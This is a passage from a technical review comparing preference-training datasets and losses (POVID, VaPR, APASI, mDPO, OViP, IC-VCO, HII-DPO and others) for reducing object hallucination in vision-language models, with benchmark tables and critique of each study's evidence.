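$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,\Delta(y_w|x)-\beta_1\,\Delta(y^t|x)-\beta_2\,\Delta(y^n|x^n)\big).$$

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the strength of each term. Since $y^n$ has a different input, its $Z(x^n)$ doesn't cancel against $Z(x)$, so this loss also doesn't follow from DPO's derivation. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 for three epochs on the written negatives alone, then for one epoch with the full loss.

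| Negatives | CHAIR: captions with an absent object | CHAIR: mentioned objects that are absent | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 12.7% | 85.9 |
| Written by GPT-4V | 39.6% | 6.3% | 86.0 |
| From noised images | 50.4% | 9.6% | 85.2 |
| Both | 31.8% | 5.4% | 86.9 |

These were strong results in early 2024, and the written errors alone achieved most of the reduction. But Zhou and colleagues didn't report how many real objects the captions mentioned, so some of the improvement may come from saying less. (Amirloo and colleagues later compared POVID with other datasets on the same model.)

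### Length and style as giveaways

In 76% of POVID's pairs, the rejected answer is longer, by an average of 13 tokens. A model could learn to prefer the chosen answers just by favoring shorter ones, without using the image. This is the shallow pattern $Y_s$ from RLHF-V's analysis. VaPR, released in October 2025, tries to remove it.

Wadhawan and colleagues started from a larger set of LLaVA training data. They removed multiple-choice questions, questions about text in images and other unsuitable items, then used keywords to sort the remaining 270,000 or so into ten types, such as colour, counting and position. They gave GPT-4o each question, its correct answer and editing instructions for that type, and it changed as few words of the answer as it could to make it false. GPT-4o didn't get the image, since a true statement can usually be made false without it. In "There are four planes visible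 in the image", for example, it changed "four" to "six".

To compare datasets, Wadhawan and colleagues counted the words that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other:

| Dataset | Word edits between the two answers | Difference in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 |
| CSR | 97 | 27 |

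The rejected answers in the last three datasets are model outputs, so they differ more from the chosen ones. VaPR also has many short answers, which need fewer edits. Among answers of more than 100 tokens, the edit count is 19 for VaPR and 53 for POVID.

Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 picks up on length and style when it is trained on POVID's mismatched pairs. They trained the model on 17,000 POVID pairs and, separately, on 10,000 VaPR pairs with the same settings. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of pairs where DPO's implicit reward is higher for the chosen answer. It quickly reached 100% on POVID, but rose gradually on VaPR and stayed below 100%. Even before training, LLaVA-1.5 gave POVID's rejected answers a much lower probability than VaPR's, although the chosen answers in the two datasets were about equally probable.

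That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. POVID's captions often contain several errors, which makes them easier to reject on accuracy alone. A more direct test would keep VaPR's errors and pad the rejected answers with extra words. Wadhawan and colleagues give examples of padded answers to illustrate the problem, but don't report training a model on them.

Pairs can also be too similar. In a method called SIMA, the model answered each of the same questions twice and picked the better answer itself. About 20% of these pairs were exact duplicates, and reward accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing.

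Models trained on VaPR beat those trained on POVID by 4–5% for LLaVA-1.5 and 2–3% for Qwen2-VL, averaged over ten benchmarks. The two datasets also differ in their questions and in the model that did the editing, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of matching alone.

### Why VaPR's gains shrink on newer models

With all 30,000 pairs, VaPR's average gain was 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. The gains shrink partly because they are relative and the older models started from lower scores. On NaturalBench, which uses the same questions for pairs of similar images, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 improved by 1.8 points from 12.7, a relative gain of 14%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL improved by 0.8 points from 32.0, or 2.5%. Three of the ten benchmarks account for about three quarters of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model's average gain.

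The gains also shrank in absolute terms. On LLaVA-Bench, the same LLaVA model gained 11.4 points, while the same Qwen2.5-VL model gained 0.1. Wadhawan and colleagues think that stronger models need more data to change. LLaVA-1.5 already improved a good deal after 3,000 pairs, while the Qwen models benefited more from the larger sets. But even with 30,000 pairs, the larger Qwen2.5-VL gained only about 1% on average.

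The chosen answers may be another reason, since they came from LLaVA's training data and a newer model may already write better ones. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone barely changed LLaVA-1.5's score on LLaVA-Bench (64.8 to 64.0) but cut Qwen2.5-VL's from 101.4 to 80.2. DPO on closely matched pairs avoids most of this damage because the words that both answers share largely cancel out.

Or the newer models may no longer make these mistakes. If a model already counts the four planes correctly, it has little to learn from an example that marks "six" as wrong. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

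VaPR is also better evidence about general ability than about hallucination. Wadhawan and colleagues didn't test for invented objects in captions, and the smaller LLaVA-1.5's score on POPE fell from 85.9 to 85.4. Training made the models less likely to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, but it overcorrected, and on NaturalBench they answered "no" more often than "yes".

### APASI: the model writes its own false sentences

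In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced APASI, which has each model write its own negatives, whereas VaPR gives every model the same ones. APASI imitates three patterns in natural errors. Models tend to mention objects that usually appear together (*co-occurrence*), to rely on habits of language rather than on the image (*language prior*), and to make more mistakes towards the end of an answer (*position*).

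1. The model describes an image. This description becomes the chosen answer, including any mistakes in it.
2. A program extracts the objects from all the model's descriptions and counts how often they appear together.
3. The program picks about a fifth of the sentences in a description to replace. That usually means one, since LLaVA-1.5's descriptions average 5.5 sentences. The first sentence is exempt, and sentence $k$ of $L$ has weight $1+(k-1)/L$, so later sentences are more likely to be picked.
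4. The program chooses an object that often accompanies the others but doesn't appear in the description, and inserts it into a stock opening such as "There is a remote".
5. The model finishes the sentence without the image, and the new sentence replaces the old one.

The program checks the new object only against the model's description, so the "false" sentence may be true if the image shows a remote on the sofa that the description left out.

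Lu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and measured the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object:

| Version | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0% |
| Full method | 38.1% |
| Random object instead of a co-occurring one | 44.4% |
| No object supplied | 66.7% |
| Only the object word swapped | 49.6% |
| No preference for later sentences | 39.7% |
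| Ground-truth descriptions as chosen answers | 38.1% |

Co-occurrence accounts for about half of the improvement, and position for very little. No experiment cleanly tests the language prior. The closest is the version that only swaps object words, which loses nearly all the benefit. But those swaps produced nonsense, such as a man holding a car with long streamers, which a model can reject without seeing the picture. VaPR's small edits presumably work better because GPT-4o chose words that fit the sentence.

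The version with no object supplied shows the risk of labeling sentences as errors without checking them. When the model continued without the image, it often wrote something true, for instance that a kite was flying high in the sky. Training then penalized true sentences, and the model ended up worse than it started.

APASI's results were the same whether the chosen answers were ground-truth descriptions or the model's own flawed ones. In HSA-DPO, by contrast, better chosen answers brought nearly all the benefit. This is probably because both answers in APASI contain the same original mistakes, so the effects of training on those mistakes mostly cancel. APASI teaches the model to avoid sentences like the injected one, but it doesn't correct the original mistakes.

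Adding more errors didn't help either. Replacing 20% or 30% of the sentences gave a rate of 38.1%, but replacing 60% gave 46.4%. Using 130,000 images instead of 23,000 did lower the rate, to 23.2%. Lu and colleagues don't report coverage, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from mentioning fewer objects.

APASI also worked on Qwen2-VL, where the rate fell from 44.4% to 23.8%. But Qwen2-VL gained only 1.2 points on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 3.9 for LLaVA-1.5. Since both models wrote their own chosen and rejected answers, outdated answers can't be the only reason VaPR's gains shrank.

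An earlier method provokes errors from the model instead of writing them in or waiting for them to happen. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, collected three types of negatives from LLaVA-1.5 under conditions that made mistakes likely. For the first, they cut the last two sentences from a long, accurate caption and had the model continue it. For the second, they put a false statement about the image before the question. For the third, they gave the model only the parts of the image that it normally ignores. Training on all three types reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 51.2% to 16.6%. Coverage on AMBER barely changed (51.8% to 50.2%), so the model wasn't just saying less. The chosen answers were high-quality captions, many of them from GPT-4V,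 and may account for some of the improvement.

### Pairs that are too easy

In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a dataset contains many obvious negatives. They used BPO, a set of 180,000 pairs in which some negatives are written errors and others are answers that a model gave when the image had less influence. They estimated each pair's difficulty in two ways. One compares how well the two answers fit the image, as scored by the image-text model CLIP, and the other compares their log-probabilities under LLaVA-1.5 before preference training. A large gap in favour of the chosen answer means the pair is easy.

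During DPO training, the implicit rewards on held-out data rose higher for easy pairs than for hard ones. This is hardly surprising and doesn't by itself prove overfitting. The stronger evidence is that training made the models worse at ordinary questions about images, which GQA and SeedBench test:

| Model and training | Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object | GQA | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|---|
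| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 56.3% | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| After plain DPO | 39.0% | 60.9 | 53.5 |
| After DA-DPO | 37.0% | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 41.3% | 59.6 | 75.8 |
| After plain DPO | 34.3% | 55.0 | 73.7 |
| After DA-DPO | 28.0% | 59.2 | 75.6 |

As a remedy, DA-DPO multiplies the DPO margin by a factor that ranges from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest. This strengthens the push on easy pairs at first, but the push fades sooner as the margin grows. Once the unmultiplied margin passes about 0.9, a pair with a factor of 2 gets a weaker push than a pair with a factor of 1. Less of the training then goes to distinctions the model has already learned.

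The problem also occurs with human comparisons. On those from LLaVA-RLHF, plain DPO raised the smaller LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.7% to 58.3%, while DA-DPO lowered it to 48.0%.

Qiu and colleagues also split BPO into quarters by difficulty and trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on each quarter with plain DPO:

| Difficulty measured by | Hardest quarter | Second | Third | Easiest quarter |
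|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 41.3% | 43.0% | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| Log-probability | 46.7% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 46.3% |

These are again rates on Object HalBench. The pairs that CLIP rated easiest taught the model almost nothing about avoiding invented objects, but ranking pairs by log-probability showed no clear trend. In VaPR, Wadhawan and colleagues cite the large gap in log-probability as a sign of trouble in POVID, but a large gap may not be a problem in itself. The hardest pairs are not always the best either, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that some of the "rejected" answers in those pairs are actually correct.

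### Two sources of rejected answers, compared

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (June 2025) trained LLaVA-1.5 with plain DPO on POVID and on RLAIF-V, whose pairs are ranked answers from LLaVA-1.5 itself. This seems to be a direct comparison of written errors and models' own errors.

| Training data | Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object | MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination |
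|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| POVID | 48.9% | 56.0% |
| RLAIF-V | 19.1% | 36.6% |

The gap is very large, and it remained when Wu and colleagues switched to their own method, EMPO, which also trains on altered images and instructions (38.1% for POVID and 7.2% for RLAIF-V on Object HalBench). But the datasets also differed in size (17,332 pairs for POVID and 81,342 for RLAIF-V), images, questions and chosen answers. The paper also describes the POVID negatives inconsistently, in one place as errors written by GPT-4V and in another as answers that a vision-language model gave to altered images and instructions. The result is a good reason to prefer this version of RLAIF-V to this version of POVID, but it can't show that written errors caused the gap.

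Wu and colleagues noticed that instructions edited by GPT-4o mini differed in style from the originals and made the trained model worse, so they added checks to keep the sentence structure the same. They give no figures for this, but it supports the earlier concern about style. EMPO also gives extra weight to the tokens that name key objects. Removing those weights raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench only from 7.16% to 7.45%, so here too, weighting the important words made little difference.

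### Do the written errors resemble natural ones?

Zhou and colleagues assumed that the mistakes GPT-4V wrote for POVID resemble LLaVA's own, but didn't compare the two. They chose the error types from what researchers already believed about the causes of hallucination. Qiu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues didn't make such a comparison either. Fu, Xie and colleagues showed that LLaVA-1.5 invents more objects as its answers get longer. This justifies provoking errors late in a caption, but doesn't establish that the provoked errors are typical.

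Wadhawan and colleagues had three annotators, some of whom co-wrote the paper, check each of 500 VaPR pairs, and 97% of the rejected answers passed as properly wrong. This confirms the labels but doesn't test whether a model would make the same mistakes. Some of the edits look like mistakes a model would be unlikely to make. To keep the data varied, the researchers temporarily banned colours and numbers that GPT-4o had used too often. An orange, blue and silver train became pink, turquoise and white, and a mostly white living room became turquoise. VaPR also spreads its errors fairly evenly across the question types, whereas the errors that annotators corrected in RLHF-V were mostly about objects, positions and numbers.

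Only Lu and colleagues measured natural errors and built their negatives to match them. Of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 invented, 98% also appeared alongside the real objects in its other descriptions, and 67.9% were among the five that did so most often. This supports using co-occurring objects in the negatives. These objects also gave better results than random ones, which suggests that resemblance to natural errors matters for training.

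The match is still partial because APASI injects only sentences about absent objects and doesn't set out to imitate wrong positions, numbers or attributes. The evidence that the language prior caused the original errors is also weak. Lu and colleagues found that the image had more influence on the model's word choices after APASI training, but this is an effect of the method and doesn't show what caused those errors.

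APASI's own figures suggest that it imitates the effect of position too weakly. Deleting the second sentence from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions lowered the share with an invented object by 1.4 points, while deleting the fifth lowered it by 14 points, ten times as much. Yet in a five-sentence description, APASI's weights make the fifth sentence only one and a half times as likely to be replaced as the second. The small benefit from position in APASI's experiments may therefore reflect these weights more than the importance of position.

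## Negatives made by changing the image: OViP, HII-DPO and IC-VCO

VaPR and APASI pair two answers with one picture, and a model can often tell which answer is the chosen one without looking at the picture. Suppose a photo shows a kettle on a kitchen stove. The chosen answer is "A kettle stands on the stove" and the rejected one is "A birdcage stands on the stove". A model would pick the kettle without seeing the photo, because kettles belong in kitchens. Training on this pair strengthens that guess, so the model may later mention a kettle in a kitchen that doesn't have one.

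Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested whether preference training makes use of images by deleting them from 10,000 preference pairs. They trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the pairs with and without images, and the version trained without them did about as well on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better. This evidence is not very strong, because DPO with images had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, which left little improvement to attribute to the images. Zhang, Li and Yuan (2026), in *P²-DPO*, still describe existing pairs as often "vision-agnostic".

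### The image-side loss

The remedy in mDPO is to keep the answer fixed and change the picture. Write $v$ for the right image, $v^-$ for a wrong one, $q$ for the question, and $\Delta$ again for the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The image-side preference loss is

$$L_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w|v,q)-\beta\,\Delta(y_w|v^-,q)\big).$$

The loss requires the same correct answer to become more likely with the right image than with the wrong one. A model that ignores images gets the same $\Delta$ with both, so its margin is zero and its loss stays at $\log 2$, regardless of what it has learned about kitchens. Wang, Zhou and colleagues add this loss to ordinary DPO, with an "anchor" term that discourages decreases in the chosen answer's probability.

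On Object HalBench, 44.3% of Bunny's descriptions had an invented object after plain DPO, compared with 27.0% after mDPO. Without the image-side loss, mDPO only lowered the rate to 40.3%, so that loss accounted for most of the reduction. Coverage on AMBER also fell, from 74.1% with DPO to 67.4% with mDPO.

The loss has two weaknesses. First, the term $Z$ from the derivation of DPO depends on the image, so it doesn't cancel. POVID's noised images have the same problem. Second, the loss lowers the probability of the whole answer given the changed image. If someone removes the kettle from the photo, "A kettle stands on the stove under the window" becomes false, but the stove and the window are still there, and training makes the model less likely to mention them too.

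### Cropping, retrieval and generation

Any visible difference between the two images can satisfy the loss, so a lot depends on how the wrong one is made. Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared several options on Bunny:

| Wrong image | Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| None (no image-side loss) | 40.3% |
| Unrelated photo | 40.7% |
| Random crop, 20–50% of the image | 33.7% |
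| Standard image augmentation | 32.3% |
| Random crop, 0–20% of the image | 27.0% |

Using an unrelated photo as the negative did no better on this test than having no image-side loss. A kitchen can be distinguished from a beach without checking details such as the stove.

Crops work better, but Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* that a model can still learn a shortcut: rejecting any picture that looks cropped or noisy, without comparing its details to the text. A crop can also leave the kettle in view, and the loss then penalizes a true sentence.

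The fix is to make the loss symmetric. Each image gets an answer that is true of it and false of the other, so neither image is always the wrong one. The training data consisted of about 11,000 pairs of images that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a position. For one LLaVA model, the average improvement over nine measures was 8.6% with the symmetric loss and 6.0% with a one-sided version.

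Retrieval avoids damaged pictures by using a real photo that resembles the original. In *Re-Align* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a strong model writes the chosen answer and blanks out some of its objects, attributes and relationships. A model then fills in the blanks while looking at the training-set photo most similar to the original. If the filled-in text differs enough from the chosen answer, it becomes the rejected answer, and the retrieved photo becomes the wrong image.

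For the kettle photo, retrieval might find another kitchen with a pan on the stove. That kitchen will have different walls, light and furniture, any of which is enough to tell the photos apart. It might also have a kettle, which would make the chosen answer true of both photos. Re-Align raised LLaVA-1.5's score on POPE's adversarial questions only from 85.10 to 85.16.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OViP*, instead generate the wrong image from a mistake the model has just made. This happens during training:

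1. The model answers a question about an image 16 times.
2. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 10 against a reference answer. Pairs with a large enough gap go forward, with the better answer scoring above 5 and the worse one below 5.
3. The language model describes a picture that would fit the worse answer, and an image generator draws it.
4. The model trains on the two answers with ordinary DPO, and on the two images with the image-side loss.

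If the model claims to see a kettle in a kitchen without one, an image generator draws a kitchen with a kettle, and training makes the answer "The stove is empty" less likely for that image. The negatives therefore come from the model's own errors and change as those errors change. But the generator draws a whole new kitchen, usually in a recognizably artificial style, so the model can again tell the two images apart without looking at the stove.

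OViP lowered the smaller LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 51.4% to 33.2%. Plain DPO lowered it more, to 26.6%, but also slightly reduced coverage on AMBER, from 50.0% to 48.9%, while OViP raised coverage to 51.1%. OViP also slightly improved the model's results on four general tests, whereas DPO and mDPO made them worse.

The generated images may account for little of the improvement. Liu and colleagues combined five hallucination tests into an index on which their fully trained model scores 10. Models trained with generated images scored 10.9 when the images were based on the model's current mistakes and 9.2 when they were prepared in advance. A model trained with random crops scored 9.8.

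These gaps could easily be noise. OViP's image-side loss contains an extra term for the answer's probability without any image, but at the paper's settings this term cancels out, leaving exactly the mDPO loss. Yet Liu and colleagues compared the two versions, which scored 2.35 and 2.17 on MMHal-Bench. If that test used the same settings, the losses were identical, and the 0.18 gap between their scores is still larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

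### Editing one detail

An image editor can change one detail of a picture, such as removing a kettle from a kitchen, and leave the rest alone. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, built 19,453 examples this way for their method, IC-VCO. A vision-language model plans each edit, usually by choosing a false detail in the rejected answer to make true in the picture. An image editor makes the edit, and the vision-language model rewrites the correct answer to match the new image, changing as few words as possible. It then checks the results and discards failures. The edited images average 94.7 in CLIP-based similarity to their originals, compared with 72.9 for images generated from text.

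IC-VCO also fixes the problem with $Z$. It puts both images into one prompt, with an instruction such as "respond based on the second image", and compares two answers to that prompt. If the kettle photo comes first and the edited one second, "The stove is empty" should be preferred under this instruction, and "A kettle stands on the stove" should be preferred if the instruction names the first image instead. Both answers have the same input, so $Z$ cancels. IC-VCO also trains on single images because users normally supply only one.

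Deng and colleagues trained two LLaVA models with six methods, once with generated images and once with edited ones. Before preference training, they fine-tuned each model on the correct answers from both sets, and for IC-VCO they added examples with two images. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, where higher is better. V-DPO and SymMPO are other methods that use contrasting images.

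| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave: generated | Edited | LLaVA-OneVision: generated | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

Edited images did better in all twelve comparisons, by about half a point on average. The direction of the difference is convincing, but the images weren't the only thing that changed. The edited set also has more closely matched answers, and training on it used a mask that concentrates part of the loss on the words that differ between them. The mask probably explains little, since removing it from IC-VCO lowered the score by only 0.25 points.

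Plain DPO gained 1.11 points on LLaVA-OneVision without any image-side loss. This makes sense because Deng and colleagues trained on both halves of each example. "A kettle stands on the stove" is the better answer for one photo and the worse answer for the other, so a model can't get both right without using the photos. Mirrored pairs can therefore serve the same purpose as the image-side loss without changing the DPO formula. In a separate test, replacing ordinary DPO with an image-side loss lowered the average score by 1.97 points with generated images and 0.56 with edited ones. Deng and colleagues attribute this to $Z$, but shortcuts would produce the same pattern.

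The mix of errors in the edits is also skewed. Nearly 55% change an attribute, 41% change whether an object is present, and only 4% change a relationship. In RLHF-V's corrections of natural errors, attributes made up 10% and positions 20%. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, switching to edited images raised all six methods' scores on AMBER's questions about whether objects exist, by 2 to 6 points, but lowered all six on its questions about relationships, possibly because of this skew. IC-VCO's relationship score fell furthest, from 75.6 to 70.5, below the untrained model's 74.5.

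Local edits leave a smaller shortcut, because a model can learn to detect traces of the editing. A one-sided loss such as mDPO's, which always treats the edited image as the wrong one, could teach a model to recognize edited images. Mirrored pairs make this shortcut harder to exploit because the edited image is sometimes the right one.

### HII-DPO: an altered picture and the model's own mistake

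In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove an object from an image to see whether the model mentions it anyway, then train on what the model writes.

1. An object detector finds an object in a photo and the program masks it, repeating until the detector no longer finds it.
2. The target model describes the masked photo ten times. The photo stays in the set only if at least five descriptions mention the missing object.
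3. The model describes the remaining photos sentence by sentence, and the detector checks the objects in each sentence. A pair consists of two possible next sentences after the same opening text, one accurate and one with an object that isn't there.
4. The model trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO, with the masked photo as the input for both answers.

With the kettle masked, the model might write "The kitchen has a white stove" and then continue with either "A kettle stands on it" or "There is a window above it". Training favours the sentence about the window. The model wrote both continuations, so the negative is a natural error, although an artificial image provoked it. Both answers are paired with the same image, so a strange-looking mask can't reveal which is better. The pair teaches the model not to infer a kettle from a kitchen but, unlike a mirrored pair, doesn't teach it to mention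 a kettle that is there.

Yang and colleagues also built a test from about 800 masked photos that had fooled several models. These are results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5:

| Training | Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object | AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination | Masked photos: descriptions that mention the missing object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| mDPO | 30.7% | 27.5% | 53.2% |
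| SENTINEL (sentence pairs on ordinary photos) | 5.5% | 14.6% | 38.8% |
| Random masking | 9.3% | 15.8% | 37.2% |
| HII-DPO, whole answers | 12.5% | 16.9% | Not reported |
| HII-DPO | 4.0% | 13.5% | 18.8% |

Random masking skips the second step, the filter, so it includes photos where the model was rarely fooled. Most of the improvement on the standard tests remains without the filter, but the filter halves the error rate on masked photos. Looking for the model's habitual mistakes therefore seems to help, even though the model wrote the rejected sentences in both versions.

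Sentence pairs also did much better than pairs of whole answers. This supports finer granularity, but the amount of data also differed, because each description can yield several sentence pairs but usually only one pair of whole answers.

The very low rate on Object HalBench calls for some caution, because HII-DPO masks the same 80 kinds of object that this test counts. The rate also varied with the detector's confidence threshold: it was 7.2% at 0.25, 4.0% at 0.35 and 9.3% at 0.45. Yang and colleagues apparently chose 0.35 based on these scores, which makes the final figure look better. They don't report coverage.

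HII-DPO also worked on newer models. Qwen2.5-VL mentioned the missing object in 47.0% of its descriptions before training and 17.4% afterwards. Before HII-DPO training, the model wrongly answered yes only 3.6% of the time when asked directly whether the object was visible. So it could usually detect that the object was missing, but often mentioned it anyway in its descriptions.

Masked photos are unnatural training images. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic images only to construct the answers, then training on the original photo.

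Yang and colleagues also added their masked photos to SENTINEL's data as wrong images in the image-side loss. The hallucination rate fell from 5.5% to 1.5% on Object HalBench and from 38.8% to 8.6% on masked photos. But scores fell on all four general tests, with ScienceQA dropping from 69.2 to 67.9. They think the loss made the model too cautious because it penalizes the whole answer when only one object is missing.

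## Apple's controlled comparison of preference datasets

The papers behind POVID, RLHF-V and most other datasets trained different models, with different losses and different numbers of pairs, so their results can't be ranked against each other. In July 2024, Amirloo and colleagues published an early attempt to compare datasets under the same conditions. They trained one model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.6, with plain DPO on 5,000 examples from each of three datasets. The datasets included POVID, where GPT-4V wrote errors into correct answers, and a later release of RLHF-V, where people corrected answers from Muffin and other models.

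The third was VLFeedback, which uses ranking. *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) collected 80,258 prompts from nine sources and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, answer each one. GPT-4V scored every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and the average of the three scores determined the ranking. The usual figure of 80,000 is the number of prompts, each of which gives up to six pairs. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger release with 399,400 pairs, at a cost of about 0.4 cents per prompt.

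VLFeedback's rejected answers contain natural errors, but mostly those of models other than LLaVA 1.6, so they are off-policy for it. In the larger release, GPT-4V's labels matched human judgments on 76% of 200 comparisons, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. GPT-4V was also one of the models being rated. In the first release, it gave its own answers an average score of 4.70, compared with 3.98 for the runner-up. It was the strongest model, but some of that lead may reflect a preference for its own detailed style.

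### 5,000 examples from each dataset

Amirloo and colleagues used POPE, LLaVA-Bench and a new version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge, GPT-4o, is given the image. They also measured the recall of detailed captions on COCO, a photo collection with labelled objects. Higher is better on every measure, and MMHal-Bench scores run from 0 to 6.

| Training data | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judge sees image | LLaVA-Bench | COCO recall |
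|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
| VLFeedback | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 68.03 |
| POVID | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80 |
| RLHF-V | 84.39 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 64.68 |

No dataset gives the best score on every benchmark. Training on RLHF-V gives the best score on MMHal-Bench but the worst on the other three, with a drop of almost nine points on LLaVA-Bench. The fall in recall suggests that the model made fewer mistakes partly by describing less. RLHF-V's chosen answers are corrected versions of what older models wrote, and training on them probably shifted LLaVA 1.6 towards their sparser style.

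POVID did best on POPE, perhaps because both feature absent objects that are typical of the scene.

Li, Xie and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in a smaller test on another model, Qwen-VL-Chat. With 1,400 pairs from each dataset, RLHF-V reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but hurt performance on two broader tests, while VLFeedback improved perception and left the MMHal-Bench score about the same.

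More data changed the trade-off but did not remove it. Training on all 80,000 VLFeedback examples raised LLaVA 1.6's LLaVA-Bench score to 90.55, above that of the 34-billion-parameter version without preference training. But its POPE score fell to 81.84, and its MMHal-Bench score stayed at 2.99.

Small score differences in these tables are unreliable. The model's LLaVA-Bench score before preference training is 80.85 in one table and 78.96 in another, so the gains from POVID and VLFeedback at 5,000 examples could be noise. Amirloo and colleagues tried several learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths and reported the best result for each method, which probably inflates all the scores.

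In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled POPE's 500 images by hand. Among questions with the official answer "yes", they found that 9.3% of the labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% for "no". These errors lower the scores of models that correctly say no. After the corrections, InternVL2.5-26B, which said yes to 54% of the original questions, fell from first place to tenth among 17 models. The errors will also bias a comparison between two versions of LLaVA 1.6 if training makes one of them more likely to say yes.

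### Corrupted copies of the best answers

Amirloo and colleagues then kept VLFeedback's top-ranked answers and replaced the rejected ones. They had GPT-4 rewrite each top answer with a plausible mistake, such as a wrong count, colour or position, and told it to use errors that a reader couldn't spot without the picture. In later versions they restricted the prompts to ones LLaVA had seen in fine-tuning, then also restricted which model wrote the chosen answer.

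| Training data | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judge sees image | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 |
| VLFeedback as ranked, all 80,000 | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 43.85 |
| VLFeedback as ranked, 5,000 | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 |
| Corrupted copies, 5,000 | 85.59 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 37.98 |
| Corrupted copies, LLaVA prompts | 87.63 | 2.96 | 86.55 | 41.47 |
| Same, chosen answers from GPT-4V | 86.78 | 3.02 | 86.77 | 40.14 |
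| Same, chosen answers from LLaVA 1.5 | 87.52 | 3.01 | 88.64 | 42.16 |

At 5,000 examples, the corrupted copies scored higher than the ranked answers on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench, slightly lower on POPE and much lower on MM-Vet. They also scored higher than the full dataset, which has 16 times as many examples, on both hallucination tests (MMHal-Bench and POPE), but not on LLaVA-Bench or MM-Vet. The study's main comparison uses the version in the last row, which keeps most of the full dataset's gain on LLaVA-Bench and scores 5.7 points higher on POPE. That version also has different prompts and chosen answers, so corruption alone can't explain the gap.

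So training on errors invented by GPT-4 reduced hallucination in LLaVA 1.6 at least as much as training on real errors from other models. GPT-4's errors may be especially useful for training, or it may help that each rejected answer closely copies the chosen one, so that most of the training effects on their shared words cancel. Testing these explanations separately would require a training run on equally close pairs with natural errors, as in RLHF-V, but with VLFeedback's prompts and chosen answers.

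Surprisingly, the last two rows show that LLaVA 1.5's answers worked as well as GPT-4V's, or slightly better, even though LLaVA 1.5 is weaker than the model under training. In both cases GPT-4V had already picked the answers as the best of four, so they were probably decent. Li, Xie and colleagues also found little benefit in imitating GPT-4V. When they always used its answer as the chosen one, Qwen-VL-Chat's perception score on the MME benchmark fell from 1,439 to 1,210, because the model gave detailed answers where the test required short ones.

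The quality of the mistakes does matter. In side experiments, Amirloo and colleagues either had a less capable model write the mistakes or left in giveaways, such as a sentence stating that the response was incorrect. The trained model was worse in both cases, though they give no figures.

Even subtle edits can leave a giveaway. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models, here based on LLaVA 1.5, and tested how often they scored the chosen answer higher:

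| Reward model trained on | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| VLFeedback | 61% | 54% | 81% |

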